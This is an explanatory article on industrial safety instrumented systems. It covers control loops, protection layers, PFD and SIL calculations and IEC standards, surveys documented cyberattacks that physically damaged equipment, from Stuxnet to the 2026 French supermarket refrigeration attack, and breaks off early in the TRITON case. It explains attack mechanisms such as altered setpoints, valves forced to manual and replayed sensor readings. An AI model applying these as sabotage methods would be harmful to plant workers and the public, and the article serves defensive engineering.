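# Protecting industrial equipment from harmful commands: safety instrumented systems, cyber attacks and AI agents

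## How an industrial process is controlled and kept safe

Computers control refineries, chemical works, power stations and water plants by reading sensors and operating valves, pumps and breakers. Engineers call this equipment operational technology. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A wrong command can burst a vessel or wreck a machine, whether it comes from a fault, a mistaken operator, an intruder or an AI agent. Hazardous plants therefore have a separate safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down when it leaves safe limits. Engineers in functional safety, the discipline that deals with these systems, developed their methods mainly for equipment that breaks by accident, and it is much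 less clear how well those methods work when someone tries to break the equipment deliberately.

### A reactor with two hazards

A stirred reactor is about the simplest process that needs both systems. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) describes one on a testbed at Qatar University, where real industrial controllers run a simulated process. A liquid reactant flows into a vessel and turns into product, which flows out. The reaction gives off heat, and a cooling fluid in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away.

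The vessel can overfill if the control system fails or somebody leaves the valves in the wrong positions. Tantawy and colleagues assume that an overfill would kill two or more people, waste product and contaminate the ground. The vessel can also overheat if the control system fails, the coolant valve closes partly or fully, or the feed valve sticks open. They assume that overheating would kill ten or more people.

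Overheating is worse because a hotter mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, which makes it hotter still. The reaction rate climbs roughly exponentially with temperature, while the heat the jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference across the wall. Beyond a certain point the cooling cannot keep up, and the resulting runaway reaction can end in an explosion.

### The control loop

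In normal operation, the control system, which the standards call the basic process control system (BPCS), keeps the reactor away from both hazards with two loops, one for level and one for temperature. Suppose the level loop adjusts a control valve on the feed line and has a setpoint, or target value, of 60% full. A level sensor sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs the control logic and sets its outputs in a short, repeating cycle. If the reading is 64%, the PLC calculates an error of four percentage points and closes the feed valve a little. On the next cycle, it reads the level again and adjusts the valve again if needed. The temperature loop does the same with the coolant valve.

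The loop has no information about which levels are dangerous. The setpoint is a number in memory, and a PLC will fill the vessel to a setpoint of 98% as accurately as to a lower one. If the sensor reads ten points low, the loop will hold the true level ten points too high while the display looks normal. The control system is therefore one of the most likely causes of an overfill, even though it is also the first defence against one.

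People interact with the PLC in two ways. Operators use displays to monitor levels, temperatures and alarms, change setpoints, and start or stop equipment. Engineers use a computer called an engineering workstation to write control logic and load it into the PLC, which lets them replace the logic itself as well as change the values within it.

Plants usually arrange this equipment in network levels, often following the Purdue model. Sensors and valves are at the bottom, controllers are one level up, and the operators' displays are above those. The site's own servers, such as those that store process history, are on the next level, and the ordinary business network, with its email and internet access, is at the top. A buffer zone behind a firewall, called a demilitarised zone, normally separates the business network from the plant, so that a business computer can fetch production data without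 connecting directly to a controller. The Qatar testbed has this layout, with one firewall and one demilitarised zone.

### The safety function

The second system, the safety instrumented system (SIS), does much less than the first. To prevent an overfill, the reactor has a second level sensor, a separate controller called the logic solver, and a shutoff valve on the feed line. If the level passes, say, 85%, the logic solver closes the shutoff valve. This chain of sensor, logic solver and final element (the valve, breaker or motor starter that does the physical work) is one safety function, which the standards call a safety instrumented function (SIF). An SIS usually contains many SIFs, and this reactor would have another for high temperature.

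Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, sets two requirements for such a system. It must act when the process deviates in a defined way, and it must not act otherwise. The second requirement matters because every false shutdown interrupts production and forces a restart, which is risky in many plants. Operators who see too many false shutdowns are also tempted to switch the safety function off.

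A shutdown of this kind is called a trip, and it should leave the process in its safe state. Closing the feed is enough for the overfill, since the vessel cannot get any fuller, but in the overheating case the reactant already in the vessel goes on reacting, so the coolant has to keep flowing. A hot reactor is a fair example of two points Rausand makes, that some safe states last only as long as something continuously controls the equipment, and that a process may have to pass through several intermediate states to reach a safe one.

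Most trips work by removing power. Compressed air holds the shutoff valve open against a spring, and an electrically powered pilot valve keeps the air in place. When the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. A broken wire, a failed power supply or a loss of air pressure also closes the valve, so these faults only stop production. This design does not help if the logic solver wrongly keeps the current on, because the valve then stays open.

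Redundancy helps against failed parts. With two level sensors, engineers can let either one trip the reactor ("one out of two"). This makes a missed trip unlikely, but a fault in either sensor can cause a false trip. With three sensors and a rule that any two must agree to trip the reactor ("two out of three"), a single failed sensor can neither block a trip nor cause one, which is why this arrangement is common in large plants.

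The logic solver needs programming, so the safety system has an engineering workstation too. Cisco, the network-equipment company, says that safety systems work autonomously but that plants often connect them to Windows workstations for updates and maintenance. Some logic solvers also have a physical key switch. On Schneider Electric's Triconex, the normal way of loading a new program works only when someone has turned the key to the program position.

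### Protection layers in order

The safety system is one of several safeguards. IEC (2018), the International Electrotechnical Commission, puts something else ahead of all of them in the overview part of its process-safety standard: a process that is inherently safe. A vessel big enough to hold everything the feed tank contains cannot overflow, whatever any computer does. Where design cannot remove the hazard, engineers add protection layers, each a safeguard that can stop the accident by itself. At the reactor they come into play in this order:

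1. The control system holds level and temperature near their setpoints, and nearly all disturbances end here.
2. An alarm sounds and an operator carries out a defined response, such as closing a hand valve. Tantawy and colleagues count this layer only on the assumption that the operators have enough time to isolate the reactor, and they mention that more conservative analysts leave it out.
3. The safety system trips the process.
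4. A relief valve opens when the pressure in the vessel overcomes a spring, and vents the contents to a safe place. It has no logic and no network connection.
5. Containment, here a dike around the vessel, holds what has escaped.

Beyond these come fire-fighting systems and evacuation, which limit the harm once the accident has happened.

A protection layer that works against one hazard may be useless against another. The hazard study by Tantawy and colleagues lists a dike as the existing safeguard against overflow, but lists "None" for overheating. A dike will not contain an explosion, and a relief valve may do little to stop a vessel from overflowing at low pressure.

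According to Rausand, a protection layer should be specific to one hazardous event, independent of the other layers, dependable, and open to regular checks that it still works. Independence is the easiest of these to lose by accident. If the high-level alarm uses the same sensor as the level loop, a sensor that sticks at 60% causes the overfill and also keeps the alarm from sounding, so both layers fail together. Engineers usually address this by separating the control and safety systems. The degree of separation varies considerably between plants, and a data link often remains between the two systems.

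### Measuring a safety function

A demand is an event that requires a safety function to act. In the overfill case, a demand occurs when the control valve sticks open and the level climbs to 85%. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that the function fails when a demand occurs. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD. If the level loop fails once in ten years and the function has a PFD of 0.005, the risk reduction factor is 200. With no other layer in place, the vessel would then overfill from this cause about once in 2,000 years.

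The standards sort safety functions into four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below are for functions that are called on less than about once a year.

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

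Functions that face more frequent demands, or that act continuously, are rated on a different scale, in dangerous failures per hour. According to Rausand, the highest SIL among a safety system's functions applies to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent of one another.

To calculate a PFD, engineers first sort the ways in which parts fail. A safe failure, such as a shutoff valve that closes for no reason, interrupts production. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act. Automatic diagnostics find some dangerous failures within moments, such as a sensor whose signal drops out of its valid range, and technicians can often repair these in hours. Dangerous undetected failures matter most. For example, a shutoff valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working open valve until something tries to close it. To find such faults, technicians carry out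 a proof test at fixed intervals, in which they trigger the function and repair any part that doesn't respond.

The formula follows from this. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ the time between proof tests, and assume that each test returns the function to as-new condition. At a time t after a test, the probability that the function has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. A demand can come at any point in the interval, so the PFD is the average of λt from 0 to τ:

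PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

The formula divides by two because a hidden failure has, on average, existed for half the test interval when the test finds it. With 0.01 failures a year and a yearly test, the PFD is approximately 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, in the SIL 2 band. The exact value is 0.00498. Testing every six months halves the PFD to about 0.0025, and testing every two years doubles it to about 0.01, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

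Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that the PFD is also the fraction of time the function is down. On that reading, a PFD of 0.005 means that the reactor runs for an average of about 44 hours a year without anyone knowing that its overfill protection isn't working.

Engineers calculate the PFD of a whole function by adding the PFDs of the sensor, the logic solver and the final element. Suppose the 0.01 failures a year consist of 0.002 for the sensor, 0.0005 for the logic solver and 0.0075 for the valve. The contributions to the PFD are then 0.001, 0.00025 and 0.00375. This split is invented, but the pattern is realistic. Tantawy and colleagues observe that sensors and actuators are often the least reliable parts, and that designers who need more reliability mostly leave the logic solver unchanged. Although the logic solver contributes least to the PFD, it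 may matter most in an attack because it is the part that somebody can reprogram.

For redundant sensors, Lundteigen and Rausand give a PFD of (λτ)²/3 for one out of two and (λτ)² for two out of three. If each sensor fails 0.01 times a year and is tested yearly, the PFD drops from 0.005 for a single sensor to about 0.00003 for one out of two and 0.0001 for two out of three. These figures are too low because they assume that the sensors fail independently. Sensors from the same maker, in the same corrosive liquid, calibrated by the same technician, sometimes fail together. If a tenth of the failures hit all three sensors at once, these shared failures alone contribute 0.1 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.0005, which brings the total PFD for two out of three to about 0.0006. In a similar example from Lundteigen and Rausand, shared failures make up about 87% of the total.

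Repairs can also raise the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand consider two redundant channels, each tested yearly and with one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, and calculate a PFD of about 0.000026 from these failures. If the plant keeps running while a failed channel is under repair for a month, with both channels out of service, the repairs add 0.00146, more than fifty times as much. A bypass, which deliberately and temporarily disables a safety function, raises the PFD in the same way while it lasts.

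### The standards

Two IEC standards govern most work on safety instrumented systems. IEC 61508 covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. Its two objectives are to help committees write standards for particular sectors and to allow the development of safety systems where no such standard exists (IEC, 2010). In practice, makers of logic solvers and sensors design to it. Companies that build and run process plants follow IEC 61511, which applies IEC 61508 to the process industries. It covers a safety system from specification and design through installation to operation and maintenance, so that the system "can be confidently entrusted to achieve or maintain a safe state of the process" (IEC, 2016).

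As of October 2026, the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. IEC (2026) lists Part 1 of the third edition as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. *Standards Development*, a page from The 61508 Association, a British industry body, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. For IEC 61511, the February series listing in IEC (2026) shows the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

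The new edition of IEC 61508 will still leave security mostly to a separate family of standards, IEC 62443. Its scope statement says that the series sets no requirements of its own for malevolent action outside the hazard and risk analysis. The scope also adds a clarification on artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

### What the PFD leaves out

Rausand separates random hardware failures, which result from ageing and stress, from systematic ones. Nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, but the failure rate across many similar valves, λ, is steady enough to measure. Measuring it requires many valves because each one fails so rarely. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two failures per million hours would go through about 56 yearly tests before one found a fault, while the operators of a site with 25 such components could expect a fault about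 every second year.

A systematic failure always follows from a particular cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove it. For example, if an engineer enters a trip limit of 95% for a vessel that overflows at 90%, the safety function will fail on every overfill. It will still pass a yearly proof test that checks it against the written limit, and adding sensors with the same wrong limit will not prevent the failure. Since such an error has no failure rate, the standards deal with it mainly through rules about how people specify, design, check and change the system. These rules get stricter as the SIL rises.

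The PFD as calculated above measures only random hardware failure. The Norwegian oil and gas industry uses the PDS method, which adds a separate term for failures that a proof test does not reveal (Lundteigen, 2007). This makes the total more complete, but the extra term is harder to support with data than a failure rate for valves.

A deliberate attack is neither a random hardware failure nor a systematic failure. Like a systematic failure, it can make the safety function fail every time even though every part works, but a person chooses when it happens. The λτ/2 formula assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that a demand is no more likely while the function is down. An intruder who disables the overfill function and then opens the feed valve violates both assumptions, as well as the independence that lets engineers count the control and safety systems as separate layers. The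 calculated PFD would still be 0.005, while the real probability of failure would be close to 1. There is no obvious number to use instead. Tantawy and colleagues, who try to include attacks in the calculation, acknowledge that there are no agreed published data on how often attacks succeed, whereas such data exist for hardware failures.

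## How attacks through control systems have damaged equipment

Few cases of machinery broken through its own control system are publicly documented. These cases don't show how often attacks succeed, but several are documented in enough detail to trace events from the attacker's command to the broken part. The physical mechanism matters more than the industry. A water main and a uranium centrifuge can fail in much the same way, while the same attack may leave two refrigeration systems on one site in very different condition.

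### Equipment driven past its limits

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the case engineers have studied most. It targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas in thin-walled tubes to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

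Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist who analyzed Stuxnet's code, described two separate attacks in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The earlier one targeted the system that protected Iran's centrifuges from high gas pressure. The centrifuges broke down often, so the plant used this system to isolate a failing machine and relieve excess pressure in the rest of its group. Stuxnet took over the programmable controllers that ran the system and moved the valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges.

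The later attack changed the rotors' speed. The stress in the wall of a thin spinning tube is ρv², where ρ is the material's density and v is the wall's speed, so a rotor that runs 10% too fast carries 21% more stress. Stuxnet took the rotors outside their normal speed range for short periods and let them run normally for weeks in between. The machines wore out early instead of all failing on one day, and staff at a plant used to breakages could easily mistake this for poor manufacturing.

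Operators had little chance of noticing the pressure attack from the control room. Stuxnet recorded sensor readings while the plant was running normally and played them back during the attack. The controllers' original program received the same false readings, so nothing in its input would trigger a response.

There is much better evidence about Stuxnet's code than about the damage it caused. Several teams analysed the code independently, but nobody outside Iran has examined the broken machines. In December 2010, Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. They inferred this from international inspectors' counts of the machines in place, but those counts also fell for ordinary reasons.

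In mid-December 2024, 450 homes in the Danish village of Tureby lost their water because somebody had turned the pressure setting to zero, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Local workers restarted the pumps, but the next day the pressure surged and burst underground pipes. Jan Hansen, who chaired the committee that ran the supply, could no longer get into the control panel, so he went to the pumping station and found the pump running out of control. The company that made the pump controller concluded that somebody had hacked it.

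Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q4 2025* (2026) calls this a rare example of an attack with obvious physical consequences. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service publicly blamed Russia in December 2025. The Danish service named the pro-Russian group Z-Pentest as the attacker.

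Like the reactor's level loop, the Danish pump probably ran to whatever setpoint its controller held, and the pipes were too weak for the resulting pressure. A relief valve or a pressure switch wired directly to the pump's motor could have limited the surge, because neither depends on the controller's setpoint.

### An ordinary command at the wrong moment

A machine can break even when every value stays within its normal range. In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breaker.

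A generator connected to the grid turns in step with it. If the breaker opens, the generator drifts out of step, and its voltage wave moves ahead of the grid's wave or falls behind it. Call the angle between the two waves δ. If both have the same peak voltage V, the peak voltage across the open breaker is

2V sin(δ/2).

When the waves are in step, the voltage across the open breaker is zero, and closing it does almost nothing. When they are 60 degrees apart the voltage is V, and at 180 degrees it is 2V. Closing the breaker at such angles drives a large current through the generator, and the much larger grid wrenches the rotor back into line. The shock passes through the shaft and coupling to the diesel engine. After several such shocks in a few minutes, the generator in Idaho had thrown off parts and was pouring out smoke.

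Each shock lasted less than a second, too short for a person to intervene even with an accurate display. Generators normally have automatic protection that prevents the breaker from closing unless its two sides are in step. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg's *Sandworm* (2019), the Idaho test team had altered the digital relay meant to protect the generator, and the relay carried out the harmful command it should have blocked.

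The engineers filmed the test and the US government released the footage, so there is no doubt about what happened to the generator. The test proves that commands alone can wreck a generator of this size. But because it was staged with full access to the equipment, it does not show how often the protection at a working power station would prevent such damage.

A filter that compares every setpoint with an allowed range might have caught the zero in Denmark, but it would not have stopped Aurora, because "open" and "close" commands have no range. Whether closing a breaker is safe depends on the state of the generator at that instant.

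### Losing control of a hot process

An attack can damage equipment by preventing operators from shutting it down properly. The standard example is an attack on a German steelworks. Almost everything known about it comes from one short passage in the 2014 annual report of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security.

According to the BSI, attackers entered the office network and worked their way into the production networks. Control components and then whole installations began to fail. As a result, the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage.

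A blast furnace runs continuously for years. To shut it down, operators follow a planned sequence, reducing the air supply while cooling water keeps flowing through the walls. If they lose control partway, heat can damage the structure, or the iron and slag can solidify inside. Like the hot reactor in the first section, a blast furnace does not become safe just by losing power.

The BSI did not name the plant, date the attack, or explain which commands the attackers sent, what the operators saw, which safeguards were present or which parts broke. The attackers may have intended to wreck the furnace, or they may have disabled controllers without understanding what depended on them. The published passage does not show which happened, and the two possibilities call for different defences. The case is reasonable evidence that an intrusion can cause operators to lose control of a furnace, but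 it gives little support to any more specific claim.

### Automatic control removed

The refrigeration attack in Israel in May 2026 is much better documented, although only one organisation investigated it publicly. Profero, the security company that handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as an Iranian state-directed persona. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* retells Profero's findings for refrigeration engineers.

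The victim, a food producer that Profero did not name, ran an older and a newer refrigeration system, both using carbon dioxide as the refrigerant. The first sign of trouble was that temperatures were rising in the cold rooms and freezers. The engineers who came expected a mechanical fault, but they found that somebody had changed the setpoints and safety limits and switched motorised valves to manual. Somebody had also replaced the login details on the central controller, which locked the engineers out while the damage was happening.

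The attacker changed only numbers on the older system, including the thresholds for protection and alarms, and the engineers had it working again the same night. On the newer system, the attacker also took the valves that regulate gas pressure out of automatic control and left them in a fixed position.

In normal operation, the controller keeps moving these valves to hold the right pressures, and the compressors receive only vapour. When the valves stopped moving, liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors, as described in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. Liquid hardly compresses, so the force went into the machines and broke three of them. The replacements did not match the originals, and the engineers had to rework the whole system and recharge it with gas.

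The attacker changed the protection thresholds, which were values in the controller, along with the other settings. The relief valves still opened as designed and vented carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. No account mentions a burst vessel, so the valves probably protected the vessels from overpressure, but a relief valve responds to pressure and cannot stop liquid from reaching a compressor.

Recovery took so long partly because the attacker had erased the newer controller's configuration, the record of which terminal belongs to which sensor, valve or fan. The engineers traced every wire in the electrical panel and re-entered the configuration. Cooling Post reports that this happened in the newer system at this plant, while Help Net Security calls it a separate case. Both accounts rely on Profero, so their agreement about the compressors is not independent confirmation.

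### Shutdown without lasting damage to machinery

On 29 December 2025, attackers stopped a steam turbine at a Polish combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The turbine survived, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, investigated for more than three months and published a detailed account, *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

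The attackers were active in the plant's network from about 5:30 in the morning. They switched several PLCs to stop mode, which stops a controller from running its program, and set passwords that kept staff from restarting the controllers or changing their logic. At about 7:00, the turbine and the system that treats water for the process shut down. The attackers also made seven communication devices and three network switches unreachable, apparently to slow the repair. Their last observed step in the process network was opening the supervisory display, most likely to see the effects of the attack.

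Maintenance was under way, and the staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. They reported the shutdown to CERT Polska for information only, but CERT Polska knew of other attacks that day and treated it as a possible intrusion. The staff nevertheless responded quickly. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, they began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the control logic from backups.

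These backups were probably the most valuable safeguard. The outage in Poland was brief, whereas engineers in Israel who had no usable configuration spent days tracing wires. However, the reset erased the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer, Siemens, confirmed that nobody could recover them. CERT Polska had to reconstruct the attack from other devices and the staff's recollections.

The reason the turbine was not damaged is less clear. A stopped controller generally switches off its outputs, and well-designed equipment then moves to its safe position. CERT Polska does not explain whether this happened or whether separate turbine protection acted. The attackers also connected to two electronic motor drives, but the investigators could not determine what, if anything, the attackers did there. So the evidence does not show whether the attackers wanted only a shutdown or tried to do more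 and failed.

Other attacks on the same day hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to its grid operator. The operators lost remote contact and control, but the farms kept generating electricity. That day, the attackers also tried to erase the company's computers at a much larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them.

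In two cases at the renewable sites, the attackers also disabled relays whose functions include detecting and isolating electrical faults. This did no visible harm because no fault is known to have occurred while the relays were disabled. The loss of the relays would not appear in an outage report, even though it left the sites without protection they might have needed.

A senior Polish minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. But CERT Polska's investigators concluded that even the loss of all 30 renewable sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The minister's figure matches the large heat plant's number of customers, so the two statements may be about different targets. The coordinated attacks were formally attributed to Russia's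 Federal Security Service in July 2026, according to The Record, but CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

An earlier attack in Ukraine also interrupted heating, with no reports of broken machinery. In January 2024, attackers used malicious software called FrostyGoop to send unauthorised commands to heating controllers at a municipal energy company. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat in sub-zero weather and that restoring it took about two days. The heating system also gave inaccurate measurements, which does not seem to have happened in Poland.

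### Supermarket freezers in France and a power plant in Britain

On the night of 11 October 2026, refrigerators and freezers in French supermarkets began to warm up. Finance minister Roland Lescure told Parliament that the cyberattack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (2026). Coopérative U told AFP on the Monday that more than 100 of its stores were affected, but its chief executive later gave the number as 80 of its 2,000 stores.

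Frost builds up on a freezer's cold coils, so controllers regularly stop the cooling and let the coils warm until the ice melts. It is fairly well established that the attackers changed settings to make these defrost cycles run too long, as reported in The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. A monitoring team warned Jeremy Beziaud, who manages a store in Normandy, about odd temperatures that morning, and he found freezers at 40°C. His equipment was running again later the same day, but he threw away €3,000 worth of food.

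The attack certainly spoiled food, but the evidence that it caused fires is much weaker, and lasting damage to equipment is not certain. AFP reported that Paris prosecutors had indicated that the attack sparked fires (*French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Quoted directly in the same story, the prosecutors were more cautious, saying that the investigation was to "establish the link" between the attack and the food losses and fires that victims had reported. Les Mousquetaires, the group that owns Intermarché, had received no reports of fires at its affected stores, although some stores reportedly had smoke from overheating equipment (*French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*, Eastern Eye).

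It is also unclear who was responsible. No group claimed the attack at first. In early November, RetailDetail (2026) reported that pro-Russian hackers claimed to have attacked supermarket refrigerators. Five days later, it carried a report that blamed Iran for the French attack. By then, Cooling Post was reporting a second wave of attacks on supermarket refrigeration across Europe, so the two claims may refer to different events. Danfoss, a Danish maker of some of the affected controllers, said most of the compromised devices were obsolete models that no longer received updates.

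Even less is public about the British power plant. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told The Telegraph the plant was offline for four days in July 2026 and the hackers were probably Iranian. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* quotes a government source who described the site as "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity".

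Nobody has published how the attack worked, so this case isn't evidence for any particular mechanism. The plant may have stopped because attackers commanded it to, because its controllers needed rebuilding, or because its owners switched it off as a precaution. Damaged machinery could explain the four days offline, but so could careful checks before a restart.

| Date | Case | Mechanism | Damage | Strength of the source |
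|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Aurora generator test, US | Breaker closed while generator and grid were out of step | Generator destroyed | Strong: filmed test, but staged |
| About 2009–2010 | Stuxnet, Iran | Pressure and speed outside limits, behind false readings | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Strong on the code, indirect on the damage |
| Reported 2014 | Steelworks, Germany | Loss of controlled shutdown at a blast furnace | "Massive", no details | Weak: one short official passage |
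| January 2024 | District heating, Ukraine | Unauthorised commands, inaccurate measurements | None reported; about two days without heat | Moderate: summary by SANS |
| December 2024 | Water supply, Denmark | Pressure setting changed, then a surge | Burst pipes | Moderate: named witness and official attribution, through press summaries |
| 29 December 2025 | Smaller heat and power plant, Poland | Controllers stopped and locked | Brief outage, turbine unharmed | Strong: investigation by CERT Polska, with many logs lost |
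| May 2026 | Food plant, Israel | Valves taken out of automatic control | Three compressors destroyed | Moderate: detailed, but one company's findings |
| July 2026 | Small power plant, UK | Unknown | Reportedly four days offline | Weak: incident confirmed, details from unnamed sources |
| October 2026 | Supermarkets, France | Defrost cycles prolonged | Spoiled food; fires unconfirmed | Strong on the scale, incomplete on the damage |

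### How many attacks there are

The most quoted count of cyber attacks with physical impact comes from Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli company that sells cybersecurity products. It found 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

In the previous edition of its annual report, Waterfall Security (2025) counted only deliberate attacks, not mistakes or equipment failures, and its definition of physical consequences included "production delays and outages" as well as damage to equipment. If the company used the same definition to reach its figure of 57, a factory that stands idle for a day because its ordering system is down counts the same as one with a wrecked compressor. The number of attacks that damaged equipment is therefore probably far smaller.

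Waterfall has a commercial interest in the subject, and its 2025 edition is openly aimed in part at security teams seeking funding, which is a reason to read its definition closely. But its count is not necessarily too high. Staff at the Polish plant first mistook the attack for a contractor's error, and the public learned of it only in August 2026, so any list compiled from public reports in early 2026 would have missed it. There may be other attacks like it that nobody has investigated.

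Unlike the cases above, most attacks that halt production use ransomware to encrypt computers on an office network. The company then stops work because it can no longer take orders, plan deliveries or send invoices, or because it fears that the attack will spread. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for several days in May 2021 after ransomware struck its business systems, although its pumps and valves still worked.

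An attack that doesn't reach the machinery can be far more expensive than one that does. The Business Times reports that a 2025 attack on the Co-op, a British retailer, disrupted deliveries and cost it more than £200 million in sales. There are no reports that the Co-op's equipment received harmful commands. Les Mousquetaires, whose refrigeration equipment did receive them, expected to lose several million euros.

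For protecting equipment, attacks that reach the machinery need to be counted separately from those that stay in the office network. Backups and a way to run the plant without the office network would have helped Colonial Pipeline, but a relief valve would not have. As a rough guide to the proportions, Kaspersky's roundup for the second quarter of 2026 contains about forty attacks on industrial organisations, and Help Net Security describes only a handful of these as reaching the machinery.

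Even a careful count of these attacks would include doubtful cases. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Meduza, hackers switched off refrigeration at a meatpacking plant near Los Angeles in 2024, more than 900 kilograms of meat spoiled, and an ammonia leak forced workers to evacuate. At a factory in Catalonia, production equipment malfunctioned and a fire broke out. Both incidents belong on a list of attacks with physical consequences, but it would take an engineering investigation to establish that the attackers' commands caused the leak or the fire, and none appears to be public.

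### What the cases share

The attackers mostly used commands that the equipment accepts in ordinary work. Operators open breakers, put valves in manual and stop controllers for maintenance, and freezers defrost several times a day. Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, a post by a company that sells network-monitoring software, argues that the attackers at the Polish plant had enough access to shut down the process with "normal" commands, without exploiting a flaw. A controller that checks only whether a message is well formed, or comes from someone with a valid login, would have carried out the commands in nearly all of these cases. How much an attacker must understand about the process to choose a harmful command varies a great deal between plants.

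Operators often misunderstood what was happening, but only sometimes because readings had been falsified. At Natanz, the readings were recordings. In a campaign against US government facilities, water systems and energy companies that began by March 2026, the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays, according to Help Net Security. The temperatures in Israel and Normandy were real, and so was the shutdown in Poland, but people there naturally assumed that a machine had broken or a colleague had made a mistake. An alarm that depends on an operator's response gives less protection than it appears to if the operator spends the first hour looking for a mechanical fault or cannot log in to the controller.

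The third weakness, and the most important for design, is that an attacker who controlled a device also controlled the safeguard. At Natanz the protection system ran on controllers that Stuxnet had taken over, and in Idaho the altered relay was itself the protection. The Israeli plant kept its safety limits in the same controller as its setpoints. Each of these safeguards looks like a protection layer on a drawing and would probably have worked against a failed sensor or a stuck valve, but none was a separate layer against an attacker who controlled the device.

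The relief valves in Israel still opened because they take no commands. A separate safety system should be similarly independent and also cover hazards that no relief valve can, provided that attackers cannot reach it as well as the control system. In 2017, intruders reached the safety system at a petrochemical plant.

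## The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant's safety system

The plant was Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical founded it as a joint venture. US prosecutors later described the plant only as a foreign refinery, but E&E News and Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) both identified it as Petro Rabigh. E&E News reporters obtained non-public documents and interviewed many people familiar with the case.

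FireEye, the security company that investigated for the plant, called the malware TRITON, its competitor Dragos called it TRISIS, and the US government called it HatMan. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes it as the first publicly known malware tailored to a safety instrumented system. Not everyone accepts that, since Stuxnet had already attacked the system that protected Iran's centrifuges.

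### The safety controllers

The plant's logic solvers were Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Each has three processor modules that run the same logic and vote on the outputs in every cycle. If one module disagrees with the other two, the controller treats it as faulty and takes it out of service. One damaged processor therefore can't cause or prevent a trip.

Some of the affected controllers protected burners. A burner's safety function cuts off the fuel when the flame goes out, because unburned gas could otherwise collect and explode. Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security specialist who reportedly led Saudi Aramco's investigation, said the worst case at the plant was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide, or an explosion from high pressure and temperature.

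### The first trip

In June 2017, one Triconex controller tripped part of the plant for no apparent reason. Idaho National Laboratory dates the shutdown to 2 June, which was a Friday, but Gutmanis described a Saturday evening with a skeleton crew on duty. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) gives only the month.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, the intruders had been in the company's office network since at least May and had reached the safety system's engineering workstation by 29 May. Rob Lee, the founder of Dragos, believes they first got in in 2014. In June, the intruders loaded an early version of the malware, and within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut down.

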